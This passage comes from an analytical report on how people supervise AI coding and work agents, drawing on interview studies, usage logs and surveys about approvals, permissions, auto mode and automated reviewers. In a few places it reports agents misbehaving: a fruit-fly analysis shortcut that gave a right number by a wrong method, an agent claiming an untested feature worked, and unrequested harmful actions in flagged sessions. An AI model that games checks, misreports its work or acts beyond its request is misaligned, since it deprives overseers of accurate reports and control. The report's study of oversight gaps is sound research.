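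Sanchez and colleagues point out that researchers study mental models through interviews, thinking aloud, drawings and prediction tests, and that the results are difficult to compare because each method rests on a different assumption about what a mental model is. People may follow a rule they cannot put into words, or state one they do not follow. To check whether a user's understanding is up to date, a researcher could ask the user whether the installed version of the agent will stop before deleting a file, then run it to test the answer.

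Small samples can still reveal users' beliefs. If one user in ten holds a certain misconception, a random sample of 18 has an 85% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹⁸). But a sample that small can't reliably show whether the misconception affects one user in ten or one in three. The interview samples also weren't random, because researchers recruited many participants through professional contacts and online communities. Salerno and colleagues collected too little background information in their survey to compare juniors with seniors or users of different tools.

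### What experience corrects

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All used agents for work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the 17 developers, mostly because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential projects.

These developers knew from experience how to hand over work. Like some of the beginners in Shome and colleagues' study, they split large tasks into pieces, but they chose pieces they could test separately. They drafted a plan with the agent before coding and sometimes wrote the most difficult part themselves to show what they wanted. One had learnt "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent entirely alone, because it would make an important technical decision and contradict it hours later.

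They had also learnt signs of trouble that a beginner would miss, such as an unusually long run. One reported that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent would start "doing random things". Another had a sense of which tasks the agent nearly always got right and which it tended to get wrong. These observations are useful, but they describe the agents of summer 2025.

Experienced users share some of beginners' frustrations. Beginners often thought it was quicker to start again than to correct an agent's work, and some of the developers thought the same about redirecting an agent halfway through a task.

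Comparing the two studies gives only a rough idea of the effect of experience because the tasks differed. The beginners planned holidays and made slides, while the developers worked on code, which they could judge for themselves. Part of the developers' advantage may have come from knowing the task rather than the agent. The advantage shrank when they worked outside their expertise. One had shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another admitted trusting the model when it used an unfamiliar code library.

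### What experience leaves wrong

The developers seldom watched their agents work. They checked the results, and Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four assumptions that made this manageable:

- The agent's plan is a faithful account of what it does.
- Code that passes its tests is correct.
- A quick look at the output, the reasoning or a summary will reveal problems.
- It is reasonable to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects.

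Five of the 17 relied on the plan. One read it, objected to anything that looked wrong and ignored the rest, explaining, "I don't care what it does in between." Reading a plan takes much less time than reading the code, and a good plan probably reduces mistakes. But it can only describe what the agent is expected to do. If the plan lists three files to edit and the agent also edits a fourth, a reviewer who checks only the plan will approve the work.

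The developer who had seen an agent contradict its own decisions was also among the five. This developer had responded by writing ever more detailed specifications, ending in tasks that the model could "blindly follow". That is a sensible precaution against an agent that forgets, but it works only if the agent follows the specification, which was the original problem. The developer had learned to plan better but still assumed that the agent would stick to the plan.

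A plan is an especially weak guide to what an agent will do after an update. The new version may write a plan with the same headings but carry it out differently, or ask for approval at different points. The interviews did not cover such a case, but a developer who judges an agent by its plan would be unlikely to notice the change.

Some users with years of experience in software were also vague about their own set-up. One used "agentic mode" because it was the default and had not explored the configuration. Another used an agent that a different team had installed, and thought that team had probably chosen the model. Users who do not know which model they are using cannot tell from a release note whether a model update affects them.

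Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the four assumptions as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. Their participants mostly delegated small tasks, where a quick check is less risky. The same habits may be less safe with agents that work for hours, but the researchers leave that question to future studies.

### A correct number from a wrong method

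A case from Passi and Singh's fieldwork in the computational biology laboratory shows most clearly how far a check of the final result can mislead. Passi also co-wrote the interview study with Dhanorkar, so the two studies are not independent.

The laboratory tests agents on tasks that resemble its ordinary research. In one task, an agent received data from videos of fruit flies and had to compare the flies' speed when a small light was on and when it was off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly, then averages those figures across the group.

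The agent produced a tidy file with values inside the permitted margin of error, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they examined its steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

The method matters because a wrong one can still give the right answer by chance. Suppose five flies move at 8, 11, 14, 17 and 20 millimetres per second. Their average is 14, and an agent that measures only the third fly will also report 14. If only the third fly's speed changes in the next recording, falling to 9, the true average is 13, but the agent will report 9. A scientist who had accepted the first result would have no reason to distrust the second.

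The same researcher described an error that is harder to notice. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list as 0, while MATLAB numbers it as 1. An agent that moves data between the two without adjusting for this can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without errors and the graph looks plausible, but each label belongs to the wrong moment in the fly's movement.

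The laboratory reruns its tasks with different agents and versions to see how performance changes. Comparing only the final answers would have missed a new version's switch from the proper method to the one-fly shortcut, because both gave an acceptable number. The scientists caught the shortcut because they knew the proper method and had time to read the record. Most people who ask an agent for an average will not check how the agent calculated it. A case study from one laboratory cannot show how often agents take such shortcuts.

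### Relearning a tool after an update

People who build products on other companies' models may have to relearn those models more often than anyone else. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports interviews with 20 people who make software-engineering agents. Some described systems that got better or worse overnight because the provider had updated the model, even though their own team had changed nothing. One said that a smaller model might be the best choice for a task until a competing model was updated a few days later and did better, forcing another switch.

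Even model improvements created work for the teams. They had written rules and fallback procedures to compensate for a weak model, and these held back the stronger model that replaced it. One interviewee said, "Today's design pattern may be tomorrow's anti-pattern." The teams had to find and remove whatever they had built around the old model.

These builders run tests that ordinary users do not, but one said it was hard to tell whether a test had failed by chance or because of a fault in the team's design.

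Accounts from people outside software development come from public posts and reviews instead of interviews. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts on X from the days after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. About 13% concerned dependence on the model, mainly for work. Users described learning its quirks, developing ways to prompt it and building their routines around its answers. One who ran a creative business called the sudden loss "a huge blow". About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, so users were not protesting only because they had to relearn a tool. OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days.

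Everyone in that protest knew that the model had changed, but they struggled because what they had learnt about the old one no longer worked. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), another study of the same protest, distinguishes between releasing a technical successor to a model and giving its users an effective replacement.

*The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) found a similar pattern in negative reviews of a chatbot app, which it matched to the version each reviewer had used. Ratings varied between releases, and dissatisfied users often compared the new version with earlier ones. The study left out positive reviews, so it cannot show how many people adapted without trouble. A reviewer who remembers a better version may also be mistaken, since the Chatbot Arena votes became harsher even when the models had not changed.

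Posts and reviews overrepresent people upset enough to write, and the 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts. The posts and reviews are also about chatbots, not agents.

Some users turn what they have learnt into instructions for the agent. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) quotes an OpenClaw user whose instructions include "verify before asserting", because the agent had once reported that a feature worked when nobody had tested it. That rule would do little harm if a later version always tested its work. An instruction to avoid a tool that used to fail is riskier, because the agent may keep avoiding the tool long after its developer has fixed it, unless the user remembers why they wrote the instruction.

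## Usage records of how people supervise agents

Companies that sell agents keep usage records, including which mode a session ran in, which requests the user refused and when the user stopped the agent. These records cover far more people than any interview study and do not depend on anyone's memory. They are better evidence of how people supervise agents than of what those people believed about the tool.

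### How researchers study logged sessions

A session leaves two kinds of record. Telemetry is what the program counts automatically, such as lines of code added or deleted. The transcript holds the user's messages, the agent's replies and its tool calls. To protect privacy, company researchers generally have a language model read and label the transcripts, and they then study the totals.

The labels can be wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) checked some of them against telemetry, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or modifying code. Labels about supervision are harder to check. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 73% of the tool calls made through the company's public programming interface appeared to involve a person in some way. A manual check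 showed that the labelling model sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower.

Independent researchers rely on logs that developers publish. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories whose developers had installed a logging tool. Anyone can inspect these sessions, but the developers are early adopters who agreed to be recorded. *AgentLogs* (2026), which presents a competing collection, adds that the method favours successful sessions, because developers have to save the logs along with their finished code.

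### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy covers Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026, when the program still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

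Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The opposite interpretation is that experienced users have given up one form of checking and the extra interruptions do not replace it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. That figure alone does not show which interpretation is right, because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and many turns need no correction.

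The two averages could also come from different people. If experienced users had automatic approval on for 40% of their turns, and interrupted 5% of those turns and 12% of the others, their overall interruption rate would be about 9%, as in the study. Yet the people who switched off approvals would interrupt no more often than beginners do. To distinguish between these interpretations, researchers would have to compare interruption rates by permission mode, ideally for the same users before and after they switched.

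Interruptions do not always show vigilance either. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, but the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so it may simply have needed less help.

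The experienced users in the study were also unusually heavy users. The study included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who tried the agent and gave up are missing from the data on experienced users, and their habits might have developed differently if they had continued.

The public logs are some evidence that users remain active. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They did so about as often when the agent wrote virtually all the code as when they wrote it themselves.

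Users who were active could still miss important problems. For example, a user can complain often about the colour of a button without noticing that the login page is insecure. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per thousand added lines when the agent wrote virtually all the code, compared with 0.12 when people wrote it. The projects may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not directly measure careless review.

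Stepping in when needed also becomes harder as people run more agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed usage of OpenAI's Codex and found that more than 10% of users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. Inside OpenAI, 28.6% of users ran five or more at once in a single week of June. Employees at the 99th percentile had agents working for about 71 hours a day in total, or roughly three agents around the clock, which nobody could watch continuously. The paper measures how much work people delegate but does not report how often they approve or refuse actions.

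Anthropic has since been more cautious about how its experienced users supervise agents. *How we contain Claude across products* calls their approach "fallible" because it requires enough technical skill and attention to notice that an agent has drifted off course. It adds that the approach is much less likely to work when people supervise several agents.

### Approvals, plans and standing permissions

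In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. The company's earlier article on containment gave about 93%. Anthropic regards the high rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but a careful reviewer would also approve 97 requests out of 100 if only three were objectionable.

Automated reviewers, which do not get tired, approve similar shares of actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the reviewer in Codex, and *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes the one in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

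| Who reviewed the action | Share approved |
|---|---|
| Claude Code users | 97% |
| Codex's automated reviewer, inside OpenAI | about 99% |
| Cursor's automated reviewer | about 96% |

The reviewers saw different requests, so the table can't be used to rank them. It shows that an approval rate is little help in judging the quality of a review unless someone knows which requests should have been refused. The experiment with 1,053 testers was informative because Anthropic had planted the dangerous command itself, whereas in ordinary use nobody has sorted the requests in advance.

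Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast with requests to approve individual actions as evidence that users scrutinise plans more. They probably do, since plans are written in ordinary language and come at a natural pause in the work. But plans also give people more to disagree with. A developer may reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong database, whereas a request to list the files in a folder leaves little to object to.

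The 97% also excludes all actions that triggered no prompt. As of June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had written a standing rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt.

Many of those rules were very broad. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python", for example, allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files, read passwords or upload a folder. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command outright and another 43% had rules like the Python one. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active command-line users or only of those with a standing rule. Nearly half of all users had given the agent almost unlimited permission in the first case,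 and about a quarter (48% of 49.5%) in the second. The share of users with standing rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI found the same habit among its own employees, a "sizable minority" of whom allowed all commands beginning with "python". One employee had given Codex standing permission to launch another copy of itself with safeguards switched off.

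A standing permission can stay in place after the knowledge the user based it on is out of date. For example, a user might allow Python commands because an older model used them only to run tests. That permission also covers whatever a newer model does with Python, and the same rule would appear in the log before and after the model changed.

Product design also affects these figures. A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can reach, and agents usually need approval only to act outside it. In an illustration that Trębacz and colleagues drew from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted a user who approved actions manually. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than its other agents. Introducing a sandbox therefore reduces the number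 of approvals and may change the approval rate, even if users are as careful as before.

Users also decide whether to accept an agent's finished work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a software newsletter, reports that developers using Cursor accept almost half of the AI's changes without manual review. Some may rely on tests or read the changes later, when combining them with a colleague's work.

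### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also used its records to compare what went wrong under manual approval and under auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model then gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, would score 7 for severity.

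Harmful actions of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison is valuable because it uses real sessions, but users chose their own mode. Auto mode was still optional and not yet open to everyone, so the people who used it may have worked for more cautious employers, known more about the product or given the agent different tasks. Someone repairing a live database might stay in manual mode because the work is dangerous. Such sessions would produce more serious accidents even if manual approval prevented some of them. Anthropic reports no adjustment for these differences.

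The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, about 6 of the flagged manual sessions and 7 of the flagged auto-mode sessions would contain serious unrequested harm, which reverses the ranking. Auto mode looks safer overall only if its sessions are less than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged (6.3 ÷ 2.4). Anthropic gives neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions, so readers cannot check this or tell how much of the gap could be chance.

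Session length may also skew the comparison in favour of manual approval. Auto mode allows longer runs, which have more opportunities to go wrong, so a comparison per action might show a bigger advantage for auto mode. The number of manual sessions with standing permissions matters too. If a broad Python rule let a harmful command through, the user never saw a prompt, so the accident would be weak evidence of how well people review requests.

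### Expertise and success

Anthropic's June 2026 report on expertise covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. A model rated each person's expertise in the task. An accountant who had never used Python could rate as an expert by stating exactly which rules a reconciliation script had to enforce.

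| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

A session was a verified success if the model rated it successful and found firm evidence, such as passing tests or saved work. The comparison adjusts for the type and estimated value of the work, the subject, the month and whether the person worked in software. Occupation mattered much less than expertise. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

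The result fits the earlier distinction between knowledge of the task and knowledge of the tool. Knowledge of the task seems to help a good deal when an agent runs into trouble. A working grasp of the subject provides most of the benefit, so a supervisor may not need to master it.

Part of the relationship may come from how Anthropic measured it. The expertise and success scores come from the same transcript, and the model based its expertise rating partly on what the person asked the agent to verify. A person who asks for tests is therefore more likely to be rated an expert, and also more likely to end up with the passing tests that count as evidence of success.

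A successful session was also not necessarily well supervised, since the agent may have read private files along the way. Experts set off about 12 actions with each prompt, compared with about five for novices, so they have more to check. The report does not measure whether they knew the agent's current permissions.

### What the logs leave out

A log can record that someone clicked "approve" after two seconds, but not whether they understood the command. The response time doesn't show this either, since an expert may recognise a command at once and someone who answers slowly may have been doing something else. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of the developers surveyed said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Logs can confirm the interventions but not the watching, because a person who watches closely and sees nothing wrong leaves the same record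 as one who isn't watching.

Logs of settings are just as limited. In a Cursor forum thread, *Run mode not respected*, a user complained about a ticked box on a permission prompt. Clicking "Run" with the box ticked approved the command and also switched the user's general setting to automated review. Someone replied, confirming this and conceding that the design was not clear enough about consent. In Cursor's records, a person who missed the box could look like someone who had chosen automated review.

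A changed default creates the same difficulty on a larger scale. In the February study, full automatic approval usually meant that a user had switched the prompts off, so it was reasonable evidence of trust. Since August, new Claude Code users on most plans have started in auto mode by default. If researchers counted those sessions as automatic approval, the share of automatically approved sessions among beginners would jump, but the increase would not be evidence that beginners trusted the agent more.

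Customers can also have the records and still not understand what the tool is doing. One organisation's Codex dashboard showed 12,092 turns in a month, and automated review accounted for more of them than the models the organisation had selected. A member asked on OpenAI's forum what the reviewer did and whether they could switch it off (*What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*).

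### Comparing behaviour before and after an update

Most of these studies compare different users, or the same product over many months. A stronger test would follow the same people through a particular update. Researchers could count refusals, interruptions, undone changes and visits to the settings page in the weeks before and after the update, and compare them with the same counts for people whose product had not changed.

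The change to Claude Code's default offered such an opportunity, because Anthropic made auto mode the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August but left it optional for Enterprise customers. If, for example, the share of sessions in which users undid the agent's work had risen from 4% to 7% on the plans that switched, and from 4% to 5% among Enterprise customers, the additional two-point rise would be a rough estimate of the new default's effect. But users might have undone more work because the agent did more without asking, not because they were unaware of the change. Anthropic published its August figures a week before the first switch, so they don't cover what happened afterwards.

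A company could isolate the effect of knowledge by making the same change for everyone but giving a randomly chosen half a much clearer notice. If that half restricted the agent's access more often or stopped unwanted actions sooner, this would show that the others had supervised worse because they knew less. The company could check whether the clearer notice had worked by asking a sample of both groups what the current setting was.

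The closest published analysis of a changed default is a study of output by Suproteem Sarkar, a finance professor at the University of Chicago. According to Cursor, the study found that companies merged 39% more sets of code changes after Cursor's agent became the default. The increase could mean that the agent was useful, that reviewers let more through, or both.

Anthropic's February study includes a rougher comparison across model releases. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The growth was smooth, without a jump at each new model, so users do not seem to have abruptly given the agent more freedom whenever the model changed. But the chart shows a seven-day rolling average, which would blur a brief reaction, and it covers a tiny fraction of turns. We would also expect smooth growth if most users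 had not noticed the new model.

Interruption rates in the public logs were similarly stable over eight months. Changes in who takes part can distort such comparisons. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an earlier release of the SWE-chat data, with 6,000 sessions, in which 44% of agent-written code survived into the developers' saved work. In the current release, with almost 18,000 sessions, the figure is 59%. Agents may have improved, users may have become less demanding, or the newer participants may work differently. Following the same users through each update would rule out the last explanation.

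## Surveys of how workers and organisations keep up

Usage records show what people clicked but not what they believed. Surveys can ask about beliefs, but how well people feel they are keeping up may not match what they know. Suppose a developer read Claude Code's instructions in July and has not looked at them since. In a November survey, this developer might not report feeling behind and might claim to understand the tool well. If asked whether a new session will stop before it edits a file, the same developer would say yes and, on most set-ups, be wrong. A colleague who feels far behind might answer correctly after a week of reading release notes. Three widely reported surveys from 2026 asked mainly about feelings, habits and opinions, so they are less useful for measuring what people know.

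### Overwhelmed by the pace

Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise but workers remain overwhelmed* (2026) covers 2,900 full-time UK workers in 29 business sectors. Of these, 61% felt overwhelmed by the pace of AI development, the same share as in 2025, while the share who felt optimistic rose from 56% to 58%. The school's announcement of the 2025 poll reported 4,640 respondents. Even if both samples were random, the polls could have missed a change of up to about two percentage points.

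Neither the press release nor the report's web page (Henley Business School, *AI attitudes*, 2026) gives the survey question behind the 61% figure. The web page describes people who "feel overwhelmed by the pace", while the release's subheading describes workers "unable to keep up with the pace of change". The second claim is stronger, because a person can feel overwhelmed by AI in general and still keep up with the one or two tools they use. Some respondents may also have been thinking about their jobs more than their software, since 36% feared that AI would replace their role.

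Some specialists feel behind too. Marc Backes, a senior software engineer quoted in Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026), called keeping up with AI "virtually impossible".

Feeling overwhelmed could make supervision better or worse. Compare the Cloud's *UK workers report AI change fatigue for second straight year* (2026) reports that caution was the most common feeling about AI at work in the Henley survey, chosen by 28%, while only 11% felt confident. Cautious people may check more, but they may also hand over less, and 63% of respondents said they sometimes chose not to use available AI tools. The survey also found that 28% worried about whether they could identify errors and bias, but it cannot show whether they miss more errors than others or look harder for them.

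More employees said AI had reduced their stress (36%) than said it had increased their workload, stress and pressure (26%), according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*.

### Hours spent looking after AI

*The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. The Work AI Institute published the results, and its sponsor is Glean, which sells a workplace AI platform, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI is cutting hours of office work*. Hinds heads the institute at Glean, according to its page *Where research and evidence meet real work*. Most of the named authors are university academics, but this is a vendor survey. One of its main conclusions, that AI tools lack the context of the organisations they work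 in, also helps sell Glean's product.

Respondents reported spending an average of 6.4 hours a week on what the survey calls "botsitting", or making AI usable. Much of that time went on things other than checking:

| Activity | Hours per week |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI context it lacked | 2.3 |
| Reviewing its output | 2.2 |
| Working out what had gone wrong and fixing it | 1.7 |
| Cleaning up, switching tools and other tasks | 0.2 |

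These figures are people's own estimates. They reported using AI for about 17 hours a week in total, so reviewing took up roughly an eighth of that time. Someone who runs five agents could need far more review time than someone who drafts three memos a week.

Another 27% of the time, or about four and a half hours, went on learning the tools and building agents. This category includes reading documentation and trying out a new model to see what it does well, which are good ways for users to keep their understanding of the tools up to date. But it also includes building workflows, and Hinds and colleagues give no breakdown, so users could have spent most of those hours keeping up, or only a few minutes.

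Of the AI users surveyed, 77% used more than one AI tool each week and 33% used four or more. If a user's understanding of each tool is wrong 20% of the time, as in the earlier relearning example, someone using four tools that change independently would be wrong about at least one of them 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴).

### Work that people could not explain

In the same survey, 41% of workers said they sometimes delivered AI-generated work they couldn't explain if asked, and 39% sometimes delivered work they had not fully checked. Such admissions were more common among people who used AI for more of their working time:

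| Behaviour | Light users (1–19%) | Moderate users (20–49%) | Heavy users (50% or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver work they couldn't explain | 24% | 43% | 54% |
| Use output they know is flawed | 6% | 12% | 16% |
| Use tools their employer hasn't approved | 24% | 39% | 49% |

Heavy users have more chances to slip, so they may slip more often without being less careful. If everyone had a 5% chance of being unable to explain any one piece of AI-assisted work, 23% of people who deliver five pieces a month would have at least one they couldn't explain, compared with 79% of people who deliver 30.

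The 41% also measures how well people understand the work, not the tool. An analyst may be unable to explain a statistical method that an agent chose but know exactly which folders the agent can open and when it will ask before acting. That analyst would still struggle to notice when the method is wrong, as the fruit-fly case showed.

The survey's headline figure is that 69% of AI users engage in "botshitting", defined as delivering work they haven't verified, don't fully understand or can't stand behind. The figure is broader than that definition suggests, because the behaviours listed as botshitting include using unapproved tools and blaming AI for one's own mistakes. Someone who used an unapproved translation tool and checked every line would count as botshitting.

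Workers describe themselves more favourably in another vendor survey, Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), where 86% said they treated AI output as a starting point and stayed "responsible for the thinking". If both results held in the same workforce, at least 27% of workers would say this and also sometimes deliver work they couldn't explain. They could be sincere on both counts, since people can hold a principle and sometimes fail to follow it.

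Hinds and colleagues also compared people who felt worn out by AI with people who didn't. The worn-out group spent a larger share of their AI time on botsitting (43% compared with 34%), and more of them admitted to at least one of the lapses (95% compared with 55%). Heavy use of AI may explain both differences, and being worn out by AI is different from being overwhelmed by how fast it changes. More than half of the people who were not worn out also admitted to a lapse, so Henley's 61% is a poor estimate of how many workers supervise badly.

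### How much freedom developers give their agents

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked more directly about supervision in a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals. Its report, *Agents on a leash* (2026), found that 59% used agents at work, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved system changes.

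Stack Overflow compares the 59% with 31% in 2025, but the earlier figure comes from its much larger annual survey. The share who used no AI-assisted technology also rose, from 14% to 21%, so the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people. Results can vary greatly depending on who answers. Temporal (2026), which sells software for running agents, surveyed more than 550 engineers and engineering leaders between 29 April and 25 May, and 80.8% said they used agents at least daily. Stack Overflow's figure for daily use, from almost the same weeks, was 37%.

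The April answers also depend on how the products worked at the time. Claude Code, one of the two agents that respondents used most, still asked for approval by default, so a developer who had never opened the settings could truthfully say that they rarely let an agent run alone. By October, the same developer would probably have been starting sessions in auto mode without having changed any settings, and their April answer would be out of date.

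Survey respondents can also overlook permissions they granted long ago. According to Anthropic's records, by June most Claude Code users had skipped prompts or told the program to stop asking about a shell command, but many could still say they rarely let the agent run entirely on autopilot.

In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, which drew 30,903 responses, trust in AI depended on the task. 48% of respondents said they trusted AI when they could easily verify the output, and 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. Stack Overflow reports that 87% had some level of trust, up from 31% the year before. But the 87% includes people who trusted AI only for low-risk tasks, and the answer options appear to be new, so the rise may be weak evidence that trust grew. Our World in Data adds that the respondents are not a random sample, because frequent users of the site are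 more likely to see the survey.

Developers mostly used AI where they could judge the result. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who developed with AI used it to write code in familiar areas, and only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. This habit makes sense when tools keep changing, because a developer's knowledge of familiar code stays valid after the tool is updated. It offers less protection against overreach, since an agent that writes good code may also read a file it shouldn't.

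### Asking questions with a right answer

Even by their own account, people may check AI-written code without fully understanding it. Inc. Russia summarises a 2026 survey in which LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, questioned 377 specialists in the United States and Europe. Of these, 82% said staff still checked most or all AI-written code by hand, but only 26% were confident that they understood it as well as code written by people. Another 58% said they understood only its general purpose, and 11% mainly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

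To find out what people know, researchers need to ask questions whose answers they can check. Wang and Yin's three questions about the mushroom AI's reasoning were a small test of this kind. In a workplace, a researcher could ask employees whether their assistant remembers earlier conversations, which folders it can read and whether it would send an email without asking, then compare the answers with the settings on their computers.

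The answer key would need a date and have to match each person's set-up, or the researcher would mark some well-informed people wrong. The correct answer to "Does Claude Code ask before it edits a file?" changed in August for people on the Pro plan and in late September for most Enterprise users. It is still yes for organisations with the HIPAA configuration and for anyone who has chosen Manual mode.

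Guessing can also inflate the results. If 60% of people answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and everyone who doesn't know picks at random, only 20% know the answer, because half of the other 80% guess correctly. A "don't know" option reduces this problem. It also separates people who are unsure, and can look the answer up, from people who are confidently wrong and see no reason to check.

Regular national surveys would be a good place for such questions. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports the first findings from a new one, which questioned the British public, young people, university students and employers in April. Asking the same factual questions each year, with an updated answer key, would show whether knowledge was improving, even if the share of people who felt overwhelmed stayed the same.

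### Who hears about a change

Employees often depend on their employer to tell them about a changed tool or a new rule for using it. In the 2026 Henley Business School survey, 60% said their employer had no AI guidelines or that they weren't sure, down from 68% in 2025. Workplace Journal (2025) reported that 49% had no formal guidelines that year, which implies that about 19% were unsure. Some of those 19% probably worked for employers with guidelines they didn't know about and so couldn't follow.

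Hinds and colleagues found that employers were more active. In their survey, 70% of workers said their organisation controlled which AI tools they could access, 68% said it had explained the reasons for its AI policy, and 60% said it regularly reviewed the policy. Their sample leans towards senior staff and technology-heavy industries, which may explain part of the difference.

Vendors often send advance notice to administrators, as GitHub did before it switched on new models by default. Whether the notice reaches the people who supervise the agent depends on how the employer divides responsibility. In the survey by Hinds and colleagues, 59% of workers said the IT department oversaw AI tools, 43% named department or team leaders, and 6% said nobody really managed them. Among retail workers, 48% named IT and 47% named department or team leaders. When IT holds the administrator's account but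 a store manager decides how staff use the agent, the manager may not learn of a new default unless IT passes the notice on. The survey does not show how often that happens.

Regularly reviewing an AI policy does not guarantee that workers check their work carefully. In professional services, such as law and accounting, only 48% of workers said their employer regularly reviewed its AI policy, compared with 60% overall. Yet 28% delivered work they couldn't explain, compared with 41% overall. These workers also trusted AI less, and they have to defend their work to clients. These differences may matter more than how often the policy is reviewed, but comparing industry averages cannot establish whether they do.

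Companies may also be slow to notice that an update has made an agent less reliable. In LeadDev's survey, 30% of respondents said their companies tracked spending on tokens, the units of text that AI providers charge for, but only 22% said their companies counted defects found after release. Some 14% said their companies had clear rules for reviewing AI-written code and applied them consistently.

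Two organisations with a commercial interest in advising or training managers also see a gap. *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of 8,989 people by the consultancy BCG, reports that the integration of agents into workflows has more than doubled since 2025, while governance lags far behind. CMI (2026), a British management institute, criticises senior leaders who champion AI but do not equip their teams to use it.

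### Agents missing from the list

An employer can warn the right people about a change only if it knows which agents each person uses. Purchase records are not enough, because staff can build many agents with one subscription. In the survey by Hinds and colleagues, 63% of workers spent at least some time building agents. The median respondent in Temporal's survey ran five agents, but the average was 10.7 because a few people ran more than a hundred. At that average, a company with 200 engineers would have 2,140 agents to list, and some might exist for only an afternoon.

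Asking employees which AI tools they use would produce an incomplete list. In the survey by Hinds and colleagues, 38% used unapproved tools and 32% hid their AI use. Even among workers who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work, 54% used unapproved tools or broke the rules for approved ones. Hinds and colleagues attribute this largely to official systems that are too slow or too limited, so banning more tools might lead people to hide more of their AI use.

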